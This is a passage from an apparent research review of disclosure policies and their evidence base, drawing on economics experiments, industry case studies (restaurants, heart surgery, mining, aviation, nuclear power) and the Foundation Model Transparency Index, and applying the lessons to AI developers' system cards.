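| Bad systems out of ten | Chance that a randomly chosen system is right | Chance that a system with a high accuracy score is right | Extra correct answers per ten decisions under partial disclosure |
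|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 80.6% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45.0% | 65.0% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 22.5% | 33.8% | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |

With six bad systems, using a system picked at random is worse than answering unaided, but using one with a high score is better, so the scores should change a sensible person's decision about whether to use a system.

Participants who saw the scores delegated to better systems, but they did not delegate more often. Their odds of picking a bad system fell by about 91% when the pool contained three bad systems, 60% when it contained six and 55% when it contained nine. Partial disclosure probably worked because participants could simply avoid any system with a low score, without calculating probabilities. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling of bad systems from three to six.

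The scores did not help people with the harder decision of whether to use an AI system at all. Erlei and colleagues found that partial disclosure did not increase the share of participants who chose the option with the higher expected payoff. Even with nine bad systems in the pool, people without full information delegated about a third of their decisions, although they would have done better deciding for themselves.

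Although participants found out after every decision whether the answer was right, their estimates of the number of bad systems hardly improved over 30 rounds. They guessed too high when there were few bad systems and too low when there were many. This looks less hopeful than the result from Jin and colleagues, perhaps because the feedback was harder to interpret. One wrong answer does not show that a system is bad, and a customer who has one bad experience with a real model is in a similar position.

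With full disclosure, anyone who expected to be right less than 90% of the time should have delegated every decision to a good system. Participants who had full disclosure avoided the bad systems and got about three more answers right in every ten than people who saw only names, but they delegated just 57.7% of their decisions. Delegating too little cost them 147 coins on average, or nearly five correct answers out of 30. Those figures imply that they were right about half the time when they answered for themselves.

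Erlei and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI. They did not measure any of these directly. They did ask about willingness to take risks, but it did not predict delegation across the experiment as a whole. Participants under full disclosure also saw nine bad systems beside each good one, which might discourage anyone from delegating. Because the group had only thirty people and the researchers did not try full disclosure with a better pool of systems, it is hard to say whether people with full information are generally this reluctant.

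Reluctance is less worrying when the subject is safety, because a customer who remains cautious after reading a good system card endangers no one. A more serious limitation here is that the researchers decided what to disclose, and all of it was true. A real developer with a high accuracy score and poor data would gladly publish only the score. Erlei and colleagues also warn that people might have underestimated the danger even under full disclosure if the bad systems had been unsafe rather than inaccurate.

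### Changing who pays the auditor

Outside a laboratory, someone has to check that disclosures are true, and may have reasons to be lenient. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to test what happens when companies no longer choose or pay their auditors.

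Since 1996, Gujarat had required many highly polluting factories to commission a yearly audit and send it to the regulator. The regulator could withdraw a dishonest auditor's certification, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, which suggests that auditors often skipped some readings. The regulator thought the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them.

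The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and lasted two years. The researchers randomly chose about half the plants for a new system with four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
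- In the second year, auditors' pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without the auditors expecting it. The legal limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants were over the limit, while the engineers found that 59% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. The auditors seem to have written down numbers that complied without looking too good. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings.

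The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the improvement did not come merely from recruiting more honest auditors. Some distortion remained, since 39% of particulate readings under the new system were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings at the same group of plants.

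Plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by 0.21 standard deviations on average about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily have been chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The size of the average reduction depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. It falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the most extreme readings are capped, though Duflo and colleagues have evidence that those readings were genuine.

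Better reports could change behaviour in Gujarat because the regulator was already willing to act. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. If the regulator had never imposed penalties, more honest audits would have given factory owners little reason to spend money on filters.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that it had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also think that the changes depend on each other. An auditor who relies on the plant for next year's business has a reason to be lenient even if someone checks a few readings, and without checks, a higher fee may only increase the auditor's profit. The changes did little to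 reduce missing reports, and roughly three plants in ten submitted no audit in a given year under either system.

### Admitting a conflict of interest

A cheaper option is to leave the payments in place and disclose them to readers. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah write in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every conflict-of-interest policy includes disclosure. But Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosing a conflict can make the advice worse.

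Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes their experiment in detail. The participants were 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some of them, the estimators, guessed the value of the coins in each of six jars after seeing the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. The others, the advisors, examined the jars closely and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. One group of advisors also earned more when the estimator was accurate, but the other advisors earned more when the estimator guessed too high. For half of the advisors with this conflict of interest, a note in large bold type under the advice disclosed it to the estimator.

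The jars contained $18.16 on average.

| | Advisor paid for accuracy | Conflict of interest, not disclosed | Conflict of interest, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

When estimators knew about the conflict, advisors raised their advice by another $4. Estimators moved only about $2.50 further from the advice than they did without the warning, and that difference was not statistically significant.

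Cain and colleagues propose two reasons for the advisors' behaviour. Advisors may exaggerate because they expect estimators to discount what they say. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which Cain and colleagues call moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) reports their later experiments on both explanations.

The result for advisors is clearer than the result for estimators. Almost everyone underestimated the value of the jars, including the advisors with no conflict, so inflated advice sometimes accidentally brought an estimator closer to the truth. With disclosure, the average estimate was only two cents from the true average. Individual guesses were still further off than without disclosure because they were more scattered, but the difference in earnings was only borderline significant (p = 0.052). Announcing the true values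 in the last three rounds did not noticeably help estimators, although three rounds leave little time to learn.

A follow-up experiment with 261 people fixed some of these problems. Participants estimated the sale prices of local houses, which they could judge more accurately, and each estimator kept the same advisor for all four rounds. The houses had sold for an average of about $190,000. Advisors paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000, whether or not they disclosed how they were paid. Advisors with a conflict of interest suggested about $236,000 if it was secret and $255,000 if they had to write out a disclosure by hand. The exaggeration appeared again, but the same team ran the experiment and recruited from the same university. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* presents more evidence of perverse effects.

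Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory results are mixed, and that some studies suggest feedback, sanctions and professional norms can reduce the harm. They argue that the studies with positive results are often unrealistic because they make it obvious that the advisor is lying. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the point seems right. Someone who knows that an advisor is lying can ignore the advice, but someone who knows only that the advisor has a financial interest has to guess how large the bias is.

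People find it hard to ignore a number even when they have good reason to. Cain's dissertation reports a test in which 112 students estimated figures such as the US population after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some read a warning that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answers in a particular direction. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

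### Expert readers and regulators

Most of the readers in these experiments were students or paid volunteers, working for small sums on subjects they knew little about. A system card also has expert readers, such as biosecurity specialists, who know which tests developers usually run and may notice that one is missing. The excessive trust that Jin and colleagues observed is therefore more likely among customers and the general public. A regulator may also be able to ask for the missing result, which no receiver in their game could do.

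Experts can still misjudge information, however. Erlei and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists made better decisions with an AI system's help when its prediction was certain, but failed to adjust properly when it was uncertain. In another study they cite, endoscopy specialists rationally combined AI advice with their own judgement. Cain describes an experiment in which estate agents' valuations of a house shifted with its asking price, although they were supposed to judge it on objective features. A regulator who starts from the developer's estimate of a risk might likewise end up too close to it, and could guard against this by making their own estimate first.

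The Gujarat reform seems easiest to apply to claims that a second team can measure again, such as how often a released model refuses dangerous requests. The engineers measured the same pollutants at the same places as the auditors, and the law set a limit for each one. The overall risk from an AI model has no comparable unit, and two honest reviewers might disagree about it. Paying reviewers to agree with a second opinion would then discourage independent judgement. Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment, and far fewer organisations may be able to assess an advanced AI model.

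Staufer and colleagues found that reports on AI tests seldom explain how the testers were chosen and paid. Disclosing this would help a regulator decide which reviews to check, but the coin-jar experiment gives some reason to doubt that it would make the reviews more honest. That result may not apply to reviews of AI models, because the reviewers have reputations to protect and may want work from other clients. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by asking professional reviewers to assess the same evidence under different payment and disclosure rules. They could also remove a known test result from system cards, give the cards to regulators' staff, and count how many ask for the missing result.

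## The record of disclosure rules in other industries

Restaurants, hospitals and mines have worked under disclosure rules for decades, with money and reputations at stake. Governments seldom assign such rules at random, as Duflo and colleagues did with auditors in Gujarat, so researchers look for natural experiments, in which a rule reaches some firms and misses others for reasons largely unrelated to their performance. The usual method, difference-in-differences, takes the change among firms under the rule and subtracts the change among the rest over the same period. It works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the rule, and the biggest dispute in this literature is over whether they would have.

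### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens, and a month later the county voted to make restaurants display hygiene grades. County inspectors had been scoring kitchens for years, and from January 1998 they also left a card for the window, with an A for 90 points or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Restaurants that scored below 70 got a card showing their numerical score.

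Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), found that restaurants' hygiene scores rose by 4.4 points, or about 5%, where displaying the grade card was compulsory, and by 3.3 points in cities that had not yet adopted the rule, where display was voluntary. That small gap looks like unraveling, but Jin and Leslie warn against reading much into it, because restaurants in those cities may have been preparing for display to become compulsory. Customers responded to the cards. Before 1998, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its score. Under compulsory display, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C.

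Scores can also rise because inspectors become more lenient once a B costs a restaurant money. To rule this out, Jin and Leslie examined hospital records. In 1998, admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Using their full model, they estimated that the grades reduced these admissions by about 20%. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades, and officials or commentators cited the hospital finding in 61% of the debates that Ho and colleagues later identified.

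Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reproduced the 20% drop but found a better explanation for it. They extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history, which peaked in 1994, just before Jin and Leslie's data begin. Illness in Los Angeles was already falling before any restaurant had a grade card, and it fell across the whole region. In neighbouring Orange County, which did not change its grading, reported salmonella dropped by 41% in 1998, about twice the drop in Los Angeles.

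Ho and colleagues also ran a placebo test, in which they applied the original model as if the rest of Southern California had introduced grades in 1998. The model showed the same benefit there. When they compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California instead of the whole state, the effect of grading disappeared. The original model also wrongly assumed that food poisoning and other digestive illnesses followed a common trend outside Los Angeles, when one was falling and the other rising.

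Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply under the same title, conceded that the decline is insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California, but stressed that it is pronounced compared with the centre and north of the state. They suggested that the Los Angeles grades might have improved restaurants throughout the south. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that San Diego is about as far from Los Angeles as New York City is from Hartford. Inspectors also needed months to reach the county's 20,000 restaurants, but the supposed benefit appears at full size across the region in the first quarter of 1998. A regional outbreak traced largely to one egg ranch fits these facts much better than a spillover does.

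Losing the hospital result also weakens the case that kitchens got cleaner, because it was the main evidence that lenient marking did not explain the higher scores. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so there is still good reason to think that customers cared and that scores rose. It is harder to say how much of the rise came from better hygiene. *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho's earlier study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found serious flaws in how grading works in practice. An overview by the Transparency Policy Project, a research group on disclosure rules, mentions grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

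A later project in San Francisco suggests that the effect of disclosure depends partly on how it is presented. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when the review site Yelp began posting the city's hygiene scores, purchase intentions fell by 12% at low-scoring restaurants relative to the others. They fell by a further 9% when Yelp added an alert that appeared only for the lowest-scoring restaurants. Restaurants that received an alert were less likely to receive a second one.

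### Report cards for heart surgeons

New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but they could adjust only for what their databases recorded, which is less than a surgeon knows after examining a patient.

A hypothetical example shows how report cards can tempt surgeons to turn away very ill patients. A surgeon has 100 patients. Eighty are fairly healthy and face a 2% risk of death with surgery. The other 20 are very ill in ways the database doesn't record, and their risk is 15% with surgery and 30% without it. If the surgeon operates on everyone, an average of 4.6 patients die and the reported death rate is 4.6%. If the surgeon turns away the 20, the reported rate falls to 2%, but an average of 7.6 of the 100 patients die.

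Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) tested for this in *Is More Information Better?* by studying elderly people who had just had a heart attack. Hospitals could not select these patients, because an ambulance takes them to hospital whatever the surgeons would prefer. Using records of nearly 1.8 million such patients from 1987 to 1994, they compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states. They measured prior illness by how much hospital care a patient had used in the previous year.

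By this measure, bypass patients in the two states became 4% to 5% healthier relative to those in other states, while heart attack patients did not. All the extra bypass operations went to people who had not been in hospital the year before. Sicker patients also received less angioplasty, an alternative treatment. Their rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from 9.4%, and their rate of repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points, from 5.5%. Deaths among them increased in only one version of the analysis. Healthier patients benefited slightly. Costs rose for both groups in the main analysis, though not significantly when Dranove and colleagues compared the two states only with their neighbours.

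Anyone who looked only at people who had the operation would have reached the opposite conclusion. In that group, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point, and earlier studies had credited the report cards with saving lives. Surgeons' choice of patients may explain the fall. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of cardiac surgeons said they had accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards.

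The main threat to the study is that only two states had these rules, so other changes in cardiac care there at the same time could distort the result. The estimated harm to sicker patients remained when the analysis included a separate trend for the two states. A more important limit is that the data cover at most four years of each scheme, which is too short for bad surgeons to leave and others to improve. The report cards also did some good, as more of the severely ill patients went to teaching hospitals, which were probably better equipped to treat them.

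Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting on everyone who has an illness, rather than everyone who has an operation, so that providers cannot influence which patients count toward their score. The equivalent for AI would be to report on every model above a certain capability level, including models deployed internally, because developers decide which models to release.

### Mine-safety records in financial reports

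An explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. Congress responded through the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks, which requires mine owners registered with the US stock-market regulator to include their safety records in their financial reports. The federal mine-safety agency had already been posting these records online since 2000, but separately for each mine and on a website that ranked 54,506th among American sites.

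This makes the rule a rare test of the effect of disclosing the same facts in a different place. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared mines owned by the 151 registered firms with mines whose owners did not have to file. At the registered firms' mines, citations for safety violations per hour of inspection fell by 11% relative to the others, and injuries fell by 13%. But coal miners also produced less per hour, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

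Investors appear to be part of the explanation. When an inspector finds an imminent danger, a US-listed owner must tell the market within four business days, and share prices fell by an average of 0.41% after these notices. Mutual funds also sold, especially those that promised to invest responsibly. *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary of the research by Christensen and colleagues from their business school, Chicago Booth, reports that funds cut their holdings more than twice as much when a danger order appeared in a filing as when it appeared only on the agency's website.

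Christensen and colleagues have good evidence against the obvious alternative explanation, that the disaster and the public anger that followed frightened large listed companies more than small private ones. When two accidents in 2006 prompted an earlier mining law that applied to every mine, the two groups reacted alike. They had also followed similar trends for the ten years before Dodd-Frank. Minor citations, which the filings leave out, did not increase, so inspectors do not seem to have protected the listed firms by downgrading serious violations.

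Government inspectors wrote the citations, so a mine owner could improve the record only by running a safer mine or persuading inspectors to issue fewer citations. An AI developer, by contrast, writes most of its own safety record. Moving its safety claims into financial reports might draw more attention to them, but would make them more reliable only to the extent that executives fear the penalties for misleading investors.

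### Choosing what to report

Selective disclosure is easiest where companies decide what to include. In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016) looked for it in the environmental reporting of 4,750 public companies headquartered in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007.

Marquis and colleagues found that the more environmentally damaging companies were less likely to disclose selectively, especially in countries where they were more exposed to scrutiny and global norms. This is encouraging, because firms with the most to hide might be expected to hide the most. But it is weaker evidence of cause than the mining study, because there was no sudden rule change to separate the effect of scrutiny from the other differences between, say, a heavily watched oil company and an obscure manufacturer. In a summary for general readers, *The globalization of corporate environmental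 disclosure*, they propose that disclosure programmes tailor their requirements to the institutions around each company.

The biggest AI developers also attract the most scrutiny, which may encourage fuller system cards. But omissions from a system card are hard to spot, because nobody outside the company has a list of the tests it ran. Campaigners, by contrast, know roughly which pollutants a cement works should report.

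Social media companies have been reporting on themselves for about fifteen years. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to 2010, when Google began publishing government requests to remove content or hand over information. Six companies issued such reports in 2012 and more than 60 did in 2015, after Edward Snowden's revelations about US surveillance had made users suspicious. Campaign groups scored the reports and published templates, and Twitter rewrote its report to match one of the templates.

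The weaknesses of platforms' voluntary reports are also familiar from AI. Each platform chose what to count and how, so readers could not compare platforms. Companies seldom gave outsiders enough access to check the figures. New voluntary reporting has also declined steeply since 2021. Twitter's successor, X, stopped updating its transparency page, which suggests that a norm that depends on reputation can fade when an owner stops caring about it.

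EU law then required the largest platforms to publish reports and specified many of the measures. In the first round, X had to reveal that more than 2,000 of its moderators had English as their primary language, compared with at most two each for Polish, Dutch and Hebrew. A company would be unlikely to volunteer that comparison. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that AI developers should report in one place, in a fixed structure and with enough context for non-specialists. They also recommend that someone other than the developer specify the contents, that all developers use the same format, and that developers explain how they produced each figure.

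### Confidential reports from pilots

Publicity gives people a reason to conceal mistakes as well as to avoid them. In December 1974 an airliner on its way to Dulles airport descended too early because of a misunderstanding and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped a crash after the same misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached other airlines.

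The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded by inviting pilots to report such incidents. Pilots were wary of confessing to the body that could take away their licences. Since 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System on the FAA's behalf. It works like this:

1. A pilot who has, for example, flown at the wrong altitude sends NASA an account within ten days. Controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report too.
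2. Analysts read the report and may telephone the pilot for details. They then remove identifying information and return the part of the form that carries the pilot's name, stamped with the date, as proof of filing.
3. NASA adds the anonymous account to a public database, and alerts the FAA or others if it reveals an urgent hazard.
4. The FAA may not use the report to punish the pilot. If it learns of the violation in some other way, it may still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension.

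The immunity covers only inadvertent violations, and it excludes crimes, accidents and cases that call a pilot's competence into question. Pilots cannot claim it if the FAA has found them in violation during the previous five years.

Each limit helps to explain why both sides keep to the bargain. The FAA gives up little, because it would never have heard of most of these errors otherwise and can still act on evidence from other sources. The promise of immunity is valuable to the pilot only because the FAA does suspend licences. Other pilots can learn from the mistake without knowing who made it.

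NASA has received well over a million reports, so the scheme plainly persuades people to report. Its effect on accidents is much less certain, because it has covered the whole country from the start, which leaves no comparison group, and aircraft, training and air traffic control have all improved in the meantime. The number of reports also can't be used to tell how common an error is, since a rise may mean that people are making more errors or that they are being more honest about them.

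Two differences make the scheme hard to transfer to AI companies. In aviation, the reporter is an individual, whose interest in keeping a licence may differ from the airline's interest in secrecy. There are also hundreds of thousands of pilots, whereas an anonymised report about an unusually capable model could have come from only a handful of companies. Judging by Ding's model, this matters because a rival may learn all it needs just from knowing that a report exists.

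### Private ratings of nuclear plants

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Their motive was that another serious accident anywhere could have ended the whole industry, hence the title of the standard study, Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other companies visits each plant, watches how operators work and rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. INPO gives the results to the company but not the public. Employees can therefore describe problems without worrying that their words will appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, and inspectors can be blunt.

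After rating the plants, INPO puts pressure on their operators by presenting the ratings to a meeting of the industry's chief executives, where the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know that the plant endangers them too. The insurer that the companies jointly own also considers the ratings when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reinforces both kinds of pressure. It has its own inspectors, publishes their findings and can close a plant.

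Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO's private pressure depended on public pressure from the NRC. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that senior management was the problem, and the company's two top executives soon left.

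A campaign group also sued to obtain safety reports that INPO had voluntarily given the NRC, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them. The court accepted that companies might otherwise stop sharing such material voluntarily. The drawback is that people who live near a plant cannot see its rating or judge whether INPO rates its own members too leniently.

Emergency shutdowns at American reactors became much less common over the following two decades. INPO probably deserves some of the credit. But the NRC also tightened its rules after the same accident, operators gained experience, and no group of plants stayed outside INPO for comparison.

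AI developers have a similar reason to watch one another if a disaster at one would bring harsh regulation on all. But they compete more than American electricity companies did in the 1980s. Most of those companies were regional monopolies, so one could explain its maintenance problems to another without losing customers. An AI developer that was equally open would give its competitors information they could use against it. Outsiders have nonetheless proposed versions of both the aviation and the nuclear scheme for AI.

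### Conditions for success

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil describe the cycle a disclosure policy must complete to work. People must get the information when and where they make a decision, understand it, and choose differently because of it. The company must then notice the change and decide that improving its conduct is the best response. They also warn that such policies tend to weaken over time, because a few companies bear the costs and have a strong incentive to lobby against them, while the benefits are spread thinly over many users. Policies last longer when organised groups speak for those users.

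The book treated restaurant grading as a model of good disclosure, but Ho and colleagues point out that its account relied on Los Angeles. The doubts about food poisoning weaken that example, though the cycle still holds up fairly well. The mining rule put information that was already public where fund managers already looked. The surgery report cards failed at the last step because surgeons found it easier to turn patients away than to improve.

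INPO completes a similar cycle, with chief executives and an insurer as the readers instead of the public. The table lists features that recur in the more successful schemes. There are too few cases to tell how much each feature contributed or whether any would work alone.

| Feature | Where it appeared | Do AI disclosures have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable measures | Restaurant scores, mine citations, INPO ratings | Mostly not. Developers choose their own tests and formats. |
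| Coverage that firms cannot choose | Inspections of every restaurant and mine; missing from the surgery report cards | Rarely. Readers seldom get a list of all tests or all internal models. |
| Users who act on the information | Diners, fund managers, nuclear chief executives and insurers | Partly. Customers, journalists and regulators read the documents, but few have a clear decision that depends on them. |
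| Verification | County and federal inspectors, INPO teams | Partly. Outsiders can test released models, but seldom internal ones or models without safeguards. |
| Sanctions | Lost revenue, falling share prices, suspended licences, plant closures | Recently, and unevenly. California and the EU can impose fines, but many promises bind only the developer that made them. |

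## Ratings and close readings of system cards

Outside raters try to make developers' documents comparable by applying the same checklist to every company. Some count the facts a company has published, and others examine whether those facts support its conclusions.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known count of AI developers' disclosures is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three times since 2023. (A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that people build other products on.) The index measures only how much companies disclose, while the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades their safety practices. The latest edition came out in December 2025, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works.

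A company can earn one point on each of 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, such as training data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 cover how people use it and what the company does after release. For example, one indicator is whether the developer tested the model's risks before release and published the results at the same time.

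The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them:

1. Seven companies wrote reports that addressed every indicator. The researchers wrote the reports for the other six from public documents, with an AI agent searching for anything they had missed.
2. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed 89% of the time and settled the rest by discussion.
3. Each company received its provisional scores and could dispute them or disclose more.
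4. The researchers then settled the final scores, which were nearly 10 points higher on average than the provisional ones.

The index also increases disclosure, because companies can release new facts during this process. An earlier study of 16 companies that had promised the White House to protect their models from theft found that 11 had published nothing about how they did so. Eight of the 13 companies in the index now describe their protections, some because the researchers asked.

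| Company | Score in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Wrote its own report | Main customers | Flagship model free to download |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | Yes | Businesses | Yes |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | Yes | Businesses | No |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Down by less than 10 | Yes | Businesses | Yes |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | No | Both | No |
| Google | 41 | −6 | Yes | Both | No |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | Yes | Businesses | No |
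| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | Yes | Both | No |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New | No | Both | Yes |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | Yes | Consumers | Yes |
| Alibaba | 26 | New | No | Both | Yes |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | No | Both | No |
| Midjourney | 14 | New | No | Consumers | No |
| xAI | 14 | New | No | Both | No |

The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of the first edition. About two-thirds of the drop since 2024 reflects a different mix of companies, including four newcomers with low scores. Among the nine companies that appear in both of the last two editions of the index, the average fell only from about 55 to 49.

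The researchers also changed the indicators, keeping nine of the 100 the same, adapting 36 from old ones and adding 55 new ones. They deliberately made some indicators harder to meet. For example, a company could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

Mistral's 37-point fall is especially hard to interpret because Mistral wrote its own report in 2024, about a model that anyone could download, while the researchers wrote the 2025 report, about a model that Mistral keeps on its own servers. Meta's 29-point fall is harder to dismiss because Meta wrote its own report both times. Meta had published a list of risky subjects it considered for Llama 2, such as terrorism and medical advice, but it published neither such a list nor a technical report for Llama 4.

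Some companies have stopped disclosing information they used to disclose, which is the clearest evidence of growing secrecy. OpenAI named its supplier of computing power in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training dataset. Wan and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so we can't infer from them how common such reversals are.

### Why the largest developers score in the middle

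Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a low ranking but have little to gain from a high one. This would fit Suijs and Wielhouwer's model, in which firms disclose just enough to keep regulators from intervening.

The first half of this suggestion has some problems. DeepSeek, which is not a member of the forum and faces different pressures, ranks between OpenAI and Meta. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025, so Meta seems to have been falling through the middle rather than aiming for it. xAI came last and apparently did not mind. The share of companies that agreed to write a report also fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford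 CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's results page. If companies feared a low rank, that share should have risen, since writing a report seems to raise the score.

The second half is more convincing. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can answer nearly every question if it wants to. The forum's members have far more money and staff than Writer or AI21 Labs. The members have had three editions to catch up with the leaders, and all five lost points in the last one.

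Another possible explanation for the ranking is that business customers ask for more information. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for those that sell to both businesses and consumers and 23 for the two that sell mainly to consumers. A bank that builds a product on another company's model takes on some of the risk, so it has reason to ask what the model was trained on. Amazon is an exception, with a score of 39.

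Ordinary users seem to exert less pressure. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The number of safety-related terms in a model's documents had almost no relation to its popularity and depended mostly on who made it. But counting terms is a crude measure of quality, and someone who downloads a free model is in a different position from a company signing a contract.

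Scores also depend on the effort a company puts into reporting. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the rest averaged 25. Wan and colleagues checked whether the first group was simply more open by looking at six indicators that a company can satisfy only with something already public, such as a change log. The first group averaged 4.6 points out of six on these, and the second averaged 3.5. So the companies that wrote their own reports were probably more open to begin with, but much of their lead came from writing the reports.

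Companies that release their flagship models openly scored higher on average only because of IBM and AI21 Labs. The five companies whose flagship models anyone can download averaged 50 points, and the other eight averaged 35. The remaining three open companies, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30.

Proprietary cost is the explanation that best fits the formal models. Wan and colleagues note that the developers thought to use the most computing power disclose the least about it. Anthropic cited competitive advantage and intellectual property for withholding information on 27 indicators, and Google argued that exact figures could help both competitors and attackers. These reasons are plausible, although companies will naturally offer respectable reasons for secrecy. IBM probably has less to protect, since it put the total cost of its model at about $10 million and the leading developers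 would probably learn little from its methods.

Thirteen companies are too few to separate these explanations statistically. IBM and AI21 Labs belong to every favoured group, because both sell mainly to businesses, wrote their own reports and release their flagship models openly.

The total score can be a misleading measure of safety. IBM leads Anthropic by 49 points overall, but IBM, Anthropic and OpenAI each earned four out of five points on safeguards. IBM earned all five points for describing the properties of its training data, while the other two earned none. A point for testing risks also doesn't depend on which risks the company tested. IBM published scores for seven kinds of harmful output, including explicit content and leaked personal data, which is useful but has little to do with the dangers that safety frameworks cover.

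### How the choice of checklist changes the ranking

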